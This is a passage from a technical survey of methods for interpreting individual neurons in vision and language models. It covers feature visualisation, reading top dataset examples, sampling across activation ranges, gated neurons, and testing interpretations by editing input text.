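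The results also varied with the random start. In 60 runs on this neuron, each with a different start, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the program once could easily have missed the pattern. Even good results left the role of a neuron in layer 3 unclear, because some of the texts that activated it most involved numbered lists, and others involved the word "depending" or words for components. It is also hard to guess what a neuron in layer 27 does from one of its more natural texts, "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m".

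Requiring natural text also reduces the advantage of optimization over searching a corpus. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on random directions in the residual stream and compared the results with a search of 100 million tokens. EPO did much better when it could produce any text, but the corpus search did slightly better when they counted only reasonably natural texts.

### Newer methods for text

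More recent work has mostly targeted the features of sparse autoencoders, which have a single meaning more often than neurons do. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 such features from Gemma and Llama models. They counted only texts within a certain range of cross-entropy, to exclude gibberish and repetition. EPO beat the strongest dataset example for 95.1% of features. A variant in which a second language model periodically rewrote the less important tokens raised this to 96.9%. GPT-4o, given the dataset examples and a written description of the feature, beat the strongest example for only 17.3%. Results from Tigges and colleagues suggest that newer AI agents are better at this.

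Some of the generated texts showed that an interpretation was mistaken. Dataset examples suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o followed the description and failed to activate the feature, while EPO succeeded.

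In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) questioned whether the text needs to be natural. Their method builds several groups of texts from words to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them by replacing tokens. It keeps the groups separate so that one early success doesn't dominate the search. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it reached higher activations than GCG for 70.4% of features and higher than EPO for 78.6%. Plain GCG also beat EPO for most features, although EPO had easily beaten GCG in *ContextBench*, where most of GCG's output was too unnatural to count.

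Three raters then rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the texts for 60 features showed the relevant pattern. ADAPT's texts scored highest. Penalising unnatural text in GCG made no significant difference. Texts with higher activations tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.645). However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples. Recognising a known pattern in a jumble of tokens is much easier than discovering an unknown one, so natural text may still help someone who has no idea what a neuron does.

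### Do generated images help people?

Feature visualisation gives image researchers an advantage only if its pictures help people understand neurons. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly excited a channel and up to nine that did the opposite. These reference images were either real photographs or images made with the method in *Feature Visualization*. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly excite the channel, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

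| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 23 | 73% | 64% |

The generated images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, and choosing channels known to be easy to interpret made no significant difference. A later study repeated the comparison on nine image models, and photographs again gave better results.

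Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. This is a good answer for everyday use, but using only photographs as test images left the main strength of feature visualisation untested, which is separating properties that usually occur together. The test images also came from the extremes of each channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

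### How generated images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation. They then added a unit A with the activation

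`A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))`

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E is 0, the second term is zero, and the program produces a picture of a doughnut. When the researchers did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, without changing its accuracy at all.

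Few researchers will study a network that someone has sabotaged in this way, so the team also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. In roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the activations from photographs of cats were about as similar to those from a generated cat as to those from photographs of flowers or aeroplanes. The similarity between generated images and photographs of the same class rose only in later layers. This is good evidence that the network processes generated images differently from photographs, but the test covered only the final class units, so it is weaker evidence about a curve detector, which is only a few layers from the pixels.

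Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess the midpoint for every other input, we will be wrong by at most half the range. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because units with the same two extremes can behave quite differently in between. The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to come up with ideas but not to confirm them. A list of a neuron's top dataset examples has much the same weakness.

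### What language researchers lose

Someone studying a single language model neuron can now generate texts for it in a few minutes, without searching a corpus. Doing this for a whole model is less practical. At 200 seconds per neuron, covering all of Llama-3-8B would take one GPU about 2.9 years, compared with 12 hours for the neurons' public dataset examples. EPO's results also vary, so several runs per neuron are advisable, which would take even longer.

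The larger loss is that the result is harder to understand. An optimised image can show at a glance that fur matters and eyes do not. An optimised text is short, but a reader must still work out which words matter and what they have in common. Thompson and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing each token in turn and colouring it according to how far the activation could fall. Researchers can also do this with real text, which is often a better way to separate two properties that usually occur together.

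Still, the lack of good feature visualisation for text probably doesn't explain much of the difference between vision and language neurons. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 92% of the time with photographs alone, and dataset examples give language researchers the equivalent of those photographs.

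## Reading the examples without being misled

Readers can easily stop at the first pattern that fits a page of text examples, even though it may be too narrow, too broad, or true of only one corpus. Reading the page in a fixed order prevents some of these mistakes, but others can be found only by checking a different corpus or weaker activations.

### From twenty passages to three hypotheses

The first step is to find the token in each passage where the activation peaks and ignore everything after it. A GPT-style model reads from left to right, so later text cannot have caused the activation. For example, the peak might fall on "fork" in "She put down her fork and finished the soup". Someone who reads the whole sentence may count "soup" as evidence that the neuron responds to meals, but the model had not yet processed that word. The word right after the peak is still worth checking afterwards,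 because the neuron may help to predict it. BERT is an exception, since it reads the text on both sides of every token.

The next step is to compare the text leading up to the peaks. If the peaks fall on different words, the reader can look for something those words or their preceding contexts share. If they all fall on one word, the reader can check whether that word also appears uncoloured in the passages. A neuron that fires on "fork" at dinner but not in "a fork in the road" is responding to more than the word. These uncoloured cases are valuable because they are the only counterexamples in a list of top examples. Elhage and colleagues saw a risk that, in their quick ratings, a neuron that fired on only some instances of a pattern could be mistaken for one that responded to all of them.

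The next step is to write down one hypothesis, specific enough to be wrong, along with a narrower and a broader rival. For the fork neuron, the hypothesis might be cutlery, with forks as the narrower rival and kitchen equipment as the broader one. All three predict a strong activation on "fork", so twenty passages about forks can't show which is right. Testing "spoon" separates forks from the other two, and testing "saucepan" separates cutlery from kitchen equipment.

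Top examples favour narrow interpretations of a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 9 on "fork", 8 on "spoon" and 7 on "saucepan". If the corpus has at least twenty passages about forks, they will fill a list of the top twenty, and the reader won't see that the neuron also responds to spoons and saucepans. Readers can also make the opposite mistake because they tend to think in categories. Someone who sees many forks may write "cutlery" because it sounds like a more sensible thing for a network to detect, even if the neuron ignores spoons. Editing the text is the quickest way to choose between the two interpretations, but someone with only a viewer can at least search for passages about spoons.

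Sometimes no single hypothesis explains all of a neuron's top examples. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to break down descriptions of each neuron's top texts into separate conditions and group the similar ones. This produced about 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the first step deliberately keeps every plausible cue and the result depends on how the program groups them. Still, a reader who has explained twelve of twenty passages should consider whether the other eight reflect a second meaning before dismissing them as noise.

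### One neuron, several convincing patterns

A pattern can fit every example shown and still depend on the choice of corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this by collecting each neuron's top sentences separately from Wikipedia, a collection of books, questions from Quora, and the question-answering dataset QNLI. For neuron 221, the top sentences among trivia questions were about songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and often began with a date, and those from books described someone taking an object out of a container. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have had a convincing interpretation and no reason to expect the other patterns.

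Readers can also find themes in sentences that have little in common. One way to guard against this is to mix a few pages of random passages in with the pages of neuron examples and see how often the random pages also seem to have a theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. Each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so a pattern found in one corpus may be specific to it. BERT also places sentences with similar meanings close together in its vector space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

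The second cause can produce a readable list even for a direction that has no special role in the network, and the researchers found the same illusion for random directions. The study also provides only limited evidence about neurons, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of the sentence. They belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues reasonably cite the study as a warning about MLP neurons, although it did not test any.

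Nanda, who built Neuroscope, interprets the result as several features each raising the neuron's activation by a different amount. Suppose songs add 9, historical dates add 6 and taking things out of containers adds 4. Songs will fill the top of the list wherever they are common. Dates will appear in a corpus without songs, and containers in a corpus without either. Each list correctly shows one thing that raises the activation, but a reader would be wrong to assume that nothing else does.

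His partial remedy is to take the top examples from the text the model was trained on, which at least gives a single answer. The examples have to come from the whole training mixture, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and the two gave different patterns for neuron 221. Even the full mixture would not reveal everything in Nanda's account, because songs would fill the list and hide both dates and containers. Keeping a separate list for each kind of text is therefore useful as well. The interpretation is safer if the lists agree, and if they disagree, the reader has found a second meaning with little extra work.

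The same thing happens with images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that classifies scenes. They used a program that labels a neuron with the object that best matches the image regions where it fires strongly, and ran it on two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that got a label from both collections, about half got very different labels (the paper gives 60 in one place and 69 in another). Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

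They doubt that polysemantic neurons explain this, since only 7 of the 69 matched both of their labels well in the same collection. That is a weak test, because if Pascal has almost no pool tables, a neuron that detects both pool tables and horses will still score close to zero for pool tables there. They recommend using images similar to those the network learned from, which is much like Nanda's advice.

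### Looking below the top of the range

Even with the right corpus, the top examples show only what the neuron does when it fires most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect occurs at these highest activations in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each test image. Then they ranked the images by how strongly each one excited the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes.

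| Images that excite the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as the average image, but 15 images are a tiny fraction of the total. A neuron can also respond to something different at weaker activations. Neuron 136, in a late layer, responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Neuron 140, in the same layer, responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

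These figures seem to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that a language model performs almost as well when all but its strongest neuron activations are removed. Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Oikarinen and Weng averaged each channel over the whole image, so a photograph with one small patch of snow can count as a weak example even if the neuron fired strongly at that patch. They also ignored whether a change helped or hurt, so many tiny, random effects can add up. Neither study can rule out that the conflict also reflects a real difference between the networks.

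Weak activations may also matter to the network without helping to explain a particular neuron. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that blocking lower ranges of activation changed an image network's predictions about as much as blocking the highest. But in one of the ranges, most neurons received the same labels, often colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue". Mid-range activations may be the most informative. In a demonstration in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), mid-range images revealed a classifier's known bias that was not apparent in the images with the strongest activations.

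Some evidence suggests that the same layering occurs in text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared how strongly neurons in Llama and GPT-2 activated on texts about different topics. For most of the polysemantic neurons examined, each topic had its own typical activation, with limited overlap between topics. If this is common, a neuron's activation of 3 may mean something different from its activation of 9, rather than a weaker version of the same thing.

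To sample the whole range, a program can divide the interval between zero and the neuron's maximum into equal bands (eight is a reasonable number) and draw random examples from each in one pass through the corpus. To keep ten examples per band, it stores the first ten tokens that fall in the band, then accepts the *n*th such token with probability 10/*n*, replacing one of the stored ten at random. This gives every token in the band the same chance of being shown. The program should also count the tokens in each band, so readers can tell whether an odd-looking band holds half the neuron's activity or almost none. Neurons that can be strongly negative also need bands below zero.

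Even if all ten examples from an activation band fit the label, as much as a quarter of the band might not fit it, at the usual 95% confidence level. If thirty examples all fit, that limit falls to about a tenth. For one neuron, Elhage and colleagues sorted around a thousand examples from different activation levels by hand.

A change of theme in the lower bands does not always mean that the neuron is polysemantic. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) sampled images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation for several image neurons. The written descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples were only slightly related to them. Descriptions of simple properties such as colour fitted the wider samples better. One reason is that the collection contained few images of each complex object. If one photograph in a thousand shows a violin, a perfect violin detector's top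 0.1% will include every violin, and nine in ten images in its top 1% will show something else. If activations fall almost to zero after the last violin, those other images are probably not evidence against the label, but if unrelated images still reach half the maximum, the label is incomplete.

### The "again" neuron

Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B (number 9634 in layer 31) is a gated neuron whose output vector points towards "again". As in any gated neuron of this type, its activation is Swish(gate input) times the other input. Its clearest pattern appears at activations well below the top of its range.

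Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, first compared each of the neuron's weight vectors with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. Both input vectors point roughly away from "again". Gerstner and Schütze call this a depletion neuron because it tends to reduce whatever it detects. The two input vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.72, where 1 would mean the same direction, so one would expect the two inputs to have the same sign most of the time and the activation to be mostly positive.

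The data contradicted this, since the two inputs most often had opposite signs.

| Gate input | Other input | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | Just before "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | Where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |
| Positive | Positive | Under 15% | 3.48 | No obvious pattern |
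| Negative | Positive | Under 15% | Not given | No obvious pattern |

The "again" pattern depends on Swish giving a small negative output, never below about −0.28, for negative inputs, a detail people often ignore. Both input vectors point away from "again", so two negative inputs mean that the stream already points somewhat towards it. A ReLU gate would output zero here and the neuron would do nothing. With Swish, if the gate input is −1.3 and the other input is −5, the activation is about −0.28 × −5 = 1.4, and the neuron adds a little more "again" to the stream. If the gate input is −6 and the other input is unchanged, Swish is only about −0.015 and the activation falls to 0.07. The neuron thus supports "again" when the gate input is a weak sign of it, and contributes almost nothing when the sign is strong.

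The limit of −0.28 also keeps these activations small, so an ordinary viewer would miss them. A list of the largest positive activations would come from the case where both inputs are positive, and a rater would reasonably write "no pattern". Adding the largest negative activations would bring in "meanwhile" and "instead". Together with the output weights, these suggest that the neuron suppresses "again" where a similar adverb fits better, which is a good partial reading. But neither list would show the neuron promoting "again", even though the sign combination that does so occurs more often than the one where both inputs are positive.

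Sampling by bands might not be enough either, because an activation of 1.4 can come from two positive inputs or two negative ones. A band around that value could mix "once" with other examples that reach it. Separating the sign combinations, as GLUScope does, makes the pattern visible.

Gerstner and Schütze still read this pattern from the strongest examples within its sign combination. In their corpus of 20 million tokens, 17.34% is about 3.5 million tokens. "Again" cannot be a likely next word at one token in six, so most of the activations in that row of the table remain unexplained. They also chose the neuron partly because its output weights pointed clearly to particular tokens, so the strongest examples may explain less about a typical neuron. For the row where both inputs are positive, they suggest that unrelated text sometimes pushes the stream away from "again" by chance, and that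 the neuron corrects the error. This is plausible, but they had not tested it.

The two papers give this neuron's activations opposite signs. In the earlier paper, the activations before "meanwhile" are positive and those after "once" are negative. Reversing both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's contribution to the stream the same, so for a gated neuron, "strongly positive" means little unless the reader knows which way w_out points.

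### Which mistakes come from text

Someone reading a page of photographs can choose a label that is too narrow or too broad, trust an unrepresentative collection, or forget the weaker activations. There is therefore as much reason to be suspicious of ten dogs' heads on an InceptionV1 page as of twenty passages about forks. None of these mistakes is a reason to think that vision neurons are easier to interpret.

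Reading order is a problem only in text, where the reader must separate the words that could have caused an activation from the words that follow. A channel in an early layer of an image network also responds to a limited area, but a viewer can crop the photograph to that area, so that everything left is a possible cause. A language neuron may also make sense only in terms of the next word. Image classifiers don't predict a next word, but their late neurons can similarly be easier to understand from the classes they support.

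The gated activation function causes the problem with signs, so the problem affects Llama and OLMo but not GPT-2, and it would also affect an image network with gated neurons. If we compared InceptionV1's ReLU neurons with a recent language model's neurons only by their largest positive activations, we would leave out half the language neurons' range but none of the vision neurons' range.

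## Editing the text to test an interpretation

Someone who suspects that a neuron responds to all cutlery, and not only to forks, can find out in a few seconds by changing "fork" to "spoon" in a sentence that excites it and running the model again. This is a text-editing probe: a person or a program changes an input text and records how the neuron's activation changes. (Researchers also use "probe" for a classifier trained on a network's activations, which is a different method.)

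An edit changes one thing and leaves the rest of the text the same. Two real sentences, one with a fork and one with a spoon, will usually also differ in length, topic and grammar, any of which could explain a difference in activation. Editing can also produce texts that have most of what the top examples share but lack one part of it. A list of top examples will rarely include these near misses, because it contains only texts that strongly activate the neuron.

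### The interactive Neuroscope

Interactive Neuroscope, a companion to Nanda's viewer Neuroscope, lets the user load a model, choose a neuron and type any text, then shows the neuron's activation on each token. Nanda recommends using it as soon as the dataset examples suggest a pattern, because guesses based on examples alone are often wrong. Neuronpedia has a similar text box on its pages, and it can also run a text through a model to find the units that respond to it most.

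*Interactive Layerscope* extends Nanda's program to show every neuron in a layer at once, because its developers could not decide which neuron to look at. The demonstration uses the original program's default text, a list of the powers of 10. A neuron that stands out on this text might respond to digits, commas, lists or the pattern of multiplication. Changing 1000 to 1007 would be a good first step towards finding out which.

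### Which edits to make, and in what order

It is best to start by pasting in a passage from the viewer and checking that its activation matches the one shown there. If it doesn't, the input may be missing earlier text or the special token that marks the start of a document, and later results will be hard to trust.

The first edit is to truncate the passage to the last *k* tokens up to the peak activation, using smaller and smaller values of *k*. This shows how much context the neuron needs and leaves a shorter text for the remaining edits. It can also separate two explanations that look the same in a viewer. Suppose the word "nappies" is split into the tokens "n", "app" and "ies", and a neuron fires on "app" in an article about babies. The neuron may detect "n" followed by "app", or the model may have selected "nappies" before producing "n", and the neuron may contribute to producing the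 remaining tokens. If the neuron still fires on "app" without the rest of the article, the first explanation is more likely.

The next step is to delete single words from the remaining text. A large fall in activation suggests that the neuron's response depends on the deleted word, though the deletion also moves the words before it closer to the token where activation peaks.

Replacing a word with a synonym or an opposite helps show whether a neuron responds to the word itself or to its meaning. If a neuron fires after "love" and also after "adore", it is probably not specific to the word "love". Replacing "love" with "hate" keeps the grammar and much of the topic, so a neuron that still fires may be detecting any strong feeling.

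Words can consist of several tokens, so the next step is to replace each token in turn with a random one to see which tokens matter. A single random token might happen to activate the neuron, so it is better to average over several. Five replacements for each token in a 64-token passage take 320 short runs, which a small model can finish quickly.

Inserting tokens tests whether the important words have to be next to each other. A neuron that fires on "cream" after "ice" might stop firing when the text becomes "ice and cream", or it might keep firing if the two words only have to be near each other.

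Finally, one can add random noise to the embedding of one token at a time. This measures how sensitive the neuron is to each token without requiring a replacement token, and it leaves the number and order of tokens unchanged. But the noisy vector doesn't correspond to any real token, so this method is best used as a check on the replacement results. The noise should be scaled to the length of a typical embedding vector, since too little will have no visible effect and too much will stop almost any neuron from activating.

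For a gated neuron, an edit that moves the activation from −5 to 0 has a large effect, but a record of only the highest activation would not show it.

### Predicting the result first

Edits are much stronger evidence when the researcher writes down beforehand which texts should excite the neuron and which should not. Otherwise, surprising results are easy to explain away. For example, if "spoon" fails to excite a supposed cutlery neuron, the researcher can always decide afterwards that the sentence was odd.

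The list needs both texts predicted to activate the neuron and texts predicted not to, because they reveal different mistakes. The hypothesis is too narrow if the neuron activates when it was predicted not to, and too broad if it doesn't activate when it was predicted to.

One neuron in Nanda's one-layer model fires on "the" after "love", apparently in craft blog comments, and is a good example for planning a test. Here are four possible test texts, each ending in "the", and what three hypotheses predict for them.

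| Test text | "Love the" anywhere | Any praise on craft blogs | "Love the" on craft blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft blog, "I love the" | High | High | High |
| Craft blog, "I adore the" | Low | High | Low |
| Court judgment, "they love the" | High | Low | Low |
| Craft blog, "I cut the" | Low | Low | Low |

Only the two middle rows can separate the hypotheses, but the top and bottom rows would show if all three were wrong. "High" needs to be defined before the test begins, for example as at least half the activation on the original passage. Using several differently worded texts for each row would reduce the risk that the result depends on one strange sentence.

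### The Eiffel Tower

Nanda gives an example in which sensible edits lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a neuron fires at the end of "Eiffel Tower", which the model reads as the four tokens " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Three of them are enough to identify the phrase, so the neuron could ignore one, though it would be natural to assume that it checks for all four. The activations in this table are invented to illustrate this, and each is for the last token of the text.

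| Edit | Tokens after the edit | Activation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | climbed · the · E · iff · el · Tower | 8.0 |
| Delete the earlier words | E · iff · el · Tower | 7.8 |
| Delete "Eiffel" | climbed · the · Tower | 0.2 |
| Delete "Tower" | climbed · the · E · iff · el | 0.1 |
| Replace "E" | climbed · the · (random) · iff · el · Tower | 0.4 |
| Replace "iff" | climbed · the · E · (random) · el · Tower | 0.3 |
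| Replace "el" | climbed · the · E · iff · (random) · Tower | 7.5 |
| Replace "Tower" | climbed · the · E · iff · el · (random) | 0.1 |
| Delete "el" | climbed · the · E · iff · Tower | 2.4 |

Replacing single tokens shows that the neuron detects " E", then "iff", then any token, then " Tower". Someone who edited only whole words would see just the first four rows, where removing the earlier text changes almost nothing and removing either word of the name stops the neuron from firing. They would wrongly conclude that it detects the complete name "Eiffel Tower".

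The last row shows why replacing a token and deleting it are different tests. Deleting "el" lowers the activation a good deal, although it doesn't matter which token is in that position. In this invented case, the neuron responds to "iff" two places before " Tower", and deleting "el" moves "iff" one place closer.

Nanda admits that the example is contrived and that most people could reasonably ignore the difference. In ordinary text, " E" and "iff" before " Tower" nearly always mean the Eiffel Tower. The difference would matter to someone tracing how the model recognises the name, who might waste time looking for a connection from "el". It could also matter for misspellings. If "Eiffle" were split into " E", "iff" and "le", the neuron would still fire, although under the word-level interpretation it should not.

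### How an edit can mislead

The most common technical mistake is to change the tokens without noticing. In some models, " Claire" is a single token when it follows a space, but "Claire" at the start of a text becomes "Cl" and "aire". Moving the name to the start of the text therefore changes its tokens, even though the word looks the same on the screen. Deleting "Eiffel" can cause the same problem if "Tower" loses the space before it. To avoid this, an editor can split the text into tokens, edit the list, and check that every entry is still one token before running the model.

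Truncating, deleting and inserting text also change the positions of other tokens. This can affect a neuron's activation because some models, including GPT-2, add a different learned vector at each position, and some neurons may respond to position itself. To check whether activation fell because the content was removed or because the tokens moved, one can replace the passage with neutral text that has the same number of tokens.

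Random replacements also make the text unnatural. If a neuron responds to something in Python code, enough random tokens will stop the passage looking like code, and the neuron may stop activating even though none of the replaced tokens mattered individually. A drop in activation after a random replacement is therefore worth confirming with a replacement that fits the sentence.

Natural edits usually change more than one property. Translating a sentence into French to test a suspected French neuron also changes nearly every word, adds accents and may lengthen the text. A Spanish translation makes many of the same incidental changes, so it is a better comparison than the English original.

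An edit may also have no effect because the text contains the same evidence more than once. A passage of Python has many signs that it is Python, and deleting any one of them might leave a Python neuron's activation unchanged. Someone who replaced tokens one at a time could wrongly conclude that nothing in the passage matters. Replacing two at a time would reveal some of these cases, but a 64-token passage has 2,016 pairs. It is quicker to remove whole groups of tokens, such as all the keywords, and then put them back one by one.

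People also tend to stop too soon. After three edits have gone as expected, a fourth feels unnecessary, especially if it might contradict a neat interpretation. It is better to continue until each remaining plausible alternative has been tested with an edit whose result could have favored it.

### Neuron to Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated several of these edits and applied them to a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. For each neuron, they took the top 20 passages from Neuroscope, used ten to build a description, and kept the other ten to test it.

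The program first prunes each passage. It finds the token with the highest activation, discards everything after it, and then adds earlier tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. It then replaces each remaining token with a padding token, which carries no content, and measures

`importance = 1 − (activation after replacement / activation before)`

The fraction is printed upside down in the paper, which would give the most important tokens large negative scores, but the paper's explanation matches the version here. In the invented Eiffel Tower example, " E" would score 0.95 and "el" would score 0.06.

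Next, DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, predicts words that could replace each important token. Like BERT, it uses the text on both sides of a gap, so most of its suggestions are reasonably natural. The program tries them and keeps every new text that produces at least half the activation of the pruned passage. These texts show when a neuron responds to several different words in the same place.

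Finally, the program merges the texts into a graph. Each path through the graph ends at a token that excites the neuron and lists the earlier tokens that must accompany it. Where a token must be present but could be any token, the path contains an "ignore" node, which is what "el" would become. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, the program looks up each token and works backwards to check for a matching path. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one modest GPU, or nine seconds per neuron.

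Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its highest value in the training data. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two. They compared the graphs with a simple list of tokens that excite the neuron, and with a list that also requires the previous five tokens to match exactly.

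| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token list F1 | Exact-context list F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both lists in every layer, so finding out which context matters helps predict when a neuron fires. In the first layer, the token list catches 89% of firings, but fewer than half of its predictions are right. The exact-context list is right 97% of the time but catches only 13% of firings.

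The decline in scores from layer 0 to layer 5 is good evidence that short token rules describe later neurons poorly, but weaker evidence that people would find those neurons unreadable. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons needing more context and responding to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express. One neuron in layer 4, for example, needs the words "category: reptiles" and also responds to "idae", the ending of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae", at varying distances. A graph can match only exact tokens, and the program had just ten passages to learn from, so a neuron for sarcasm could score close to zero even if a person could easily name it.

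Even the early scores are probably too high. The model uses SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, and Foote and colleagues expect a typical transformer to be harder. The test passages were also among those that activated each neuron most strongly, so the scores don't cover weaker activations.

Besides using the graphs for prediction, people can search them, as Garde and colleagues do in DeepDecipher. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as trigger, and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, provided they belong to a repeated sequence. A reader looking for a shared topic in its top examples would probably have called it polysemantic. A truly polysemantic neuron can appear as several separate graphs. One neuron had three, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase, and variations on "a fun,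 over the top".

### Programs that write their own tests

Neuron to Graph can only vary texts that already activate the neuron. A language model can write new ones, including texts designed to prove an explanation wrong. In its 2023 project on GPT-2, OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanations using the activations they produced. The explanations' scores improved.

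More recent systems repeat this cycle many times, mostly on the features of sparse autoencoders, though the approach should also work for neurons. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read ten top examples for a feature and propose four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 wrote a text that should activate the feature, saw the resulting activation, and decided whether to accept, reject or refine the explanation or try another text. Neuronpedia described one feature of the language model Qwen3-4B as detecting English contractions ending in "n't", but "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and the system concluded that the feature detects "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and the tests confirmed that it did not respond to a sentence about a man locking a door.

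Across 12 layers in three models, texts written from this system's explanations activated the feature 59% of the time on average, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's explanations. The system's explanations were only slightly better at predicting activations on other text, with an average score of 0.71 against 0.64. The larger improvement on the first test is to be expected, because the system refines its explanations by writing texts that activate the feature. Such tests expose explanations that are too broad, as with "n't", but are poor at exposing ones that are too narrow. The study covered only ten features per layer.

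*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a tool with a more balanced set of tests. By default it writes 24 texts, including some that should activate the feature, some that should not, borderline cases and adversarial texts meant to make the explanation fail. The target is 80% accuracy, which requires 20 correct answers. If there were six texts of each kind, an explanation could reach that target while getting four of the six hardest wrong, so the tool's separate accuracy for each kind is more informative than the total.

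*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether supposed reasoning features really detect reasoning. The researchers first used token injection to find features that were instead responding to particular words or short phrases. For the remaining features, a language model wrote passages that involved no reasoning but might still activate the feature, and rephrased genuine reasoning to see whether the activation disappeared. A feature that detects reasoning should stay inactive on the passages without reasoning and activate on the rephrased reasoning.

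### The same tests on images

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. They wrote a program to draw artificial curves and varied their angle and tightness in small steps, which is not possible with text. This extended the tuning curve to two properties at once. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images, and they matched the curve in the neuron's feature visualisation.

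A plain drawn curve excites one of the detectors, 3b:379, even though many of the photographs that most excite it show clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs in the viewer might call it a clock neuron. Changing the curve's colour or filling it in made little difference to the detectors' responses.

A serious rival hypothesis was that the neurons respond to any shape facing the right way. The researchers tested it by drawing angles, made of two straight lines, and rounding them in stages into curves. The neurons responded weakly when one of the lines pointed in a suitable direction, and more strongly at each stage of rounding. This is close to an ideal near-miss test because the wrong shape turns into the right one in small steps and the activation rises with it.

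The plots also showed that barely visible changes in angle or tightness sometimes moved a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Someone who tested only a few drawings might have hit one of these changes and drawn the wrong conclusion.

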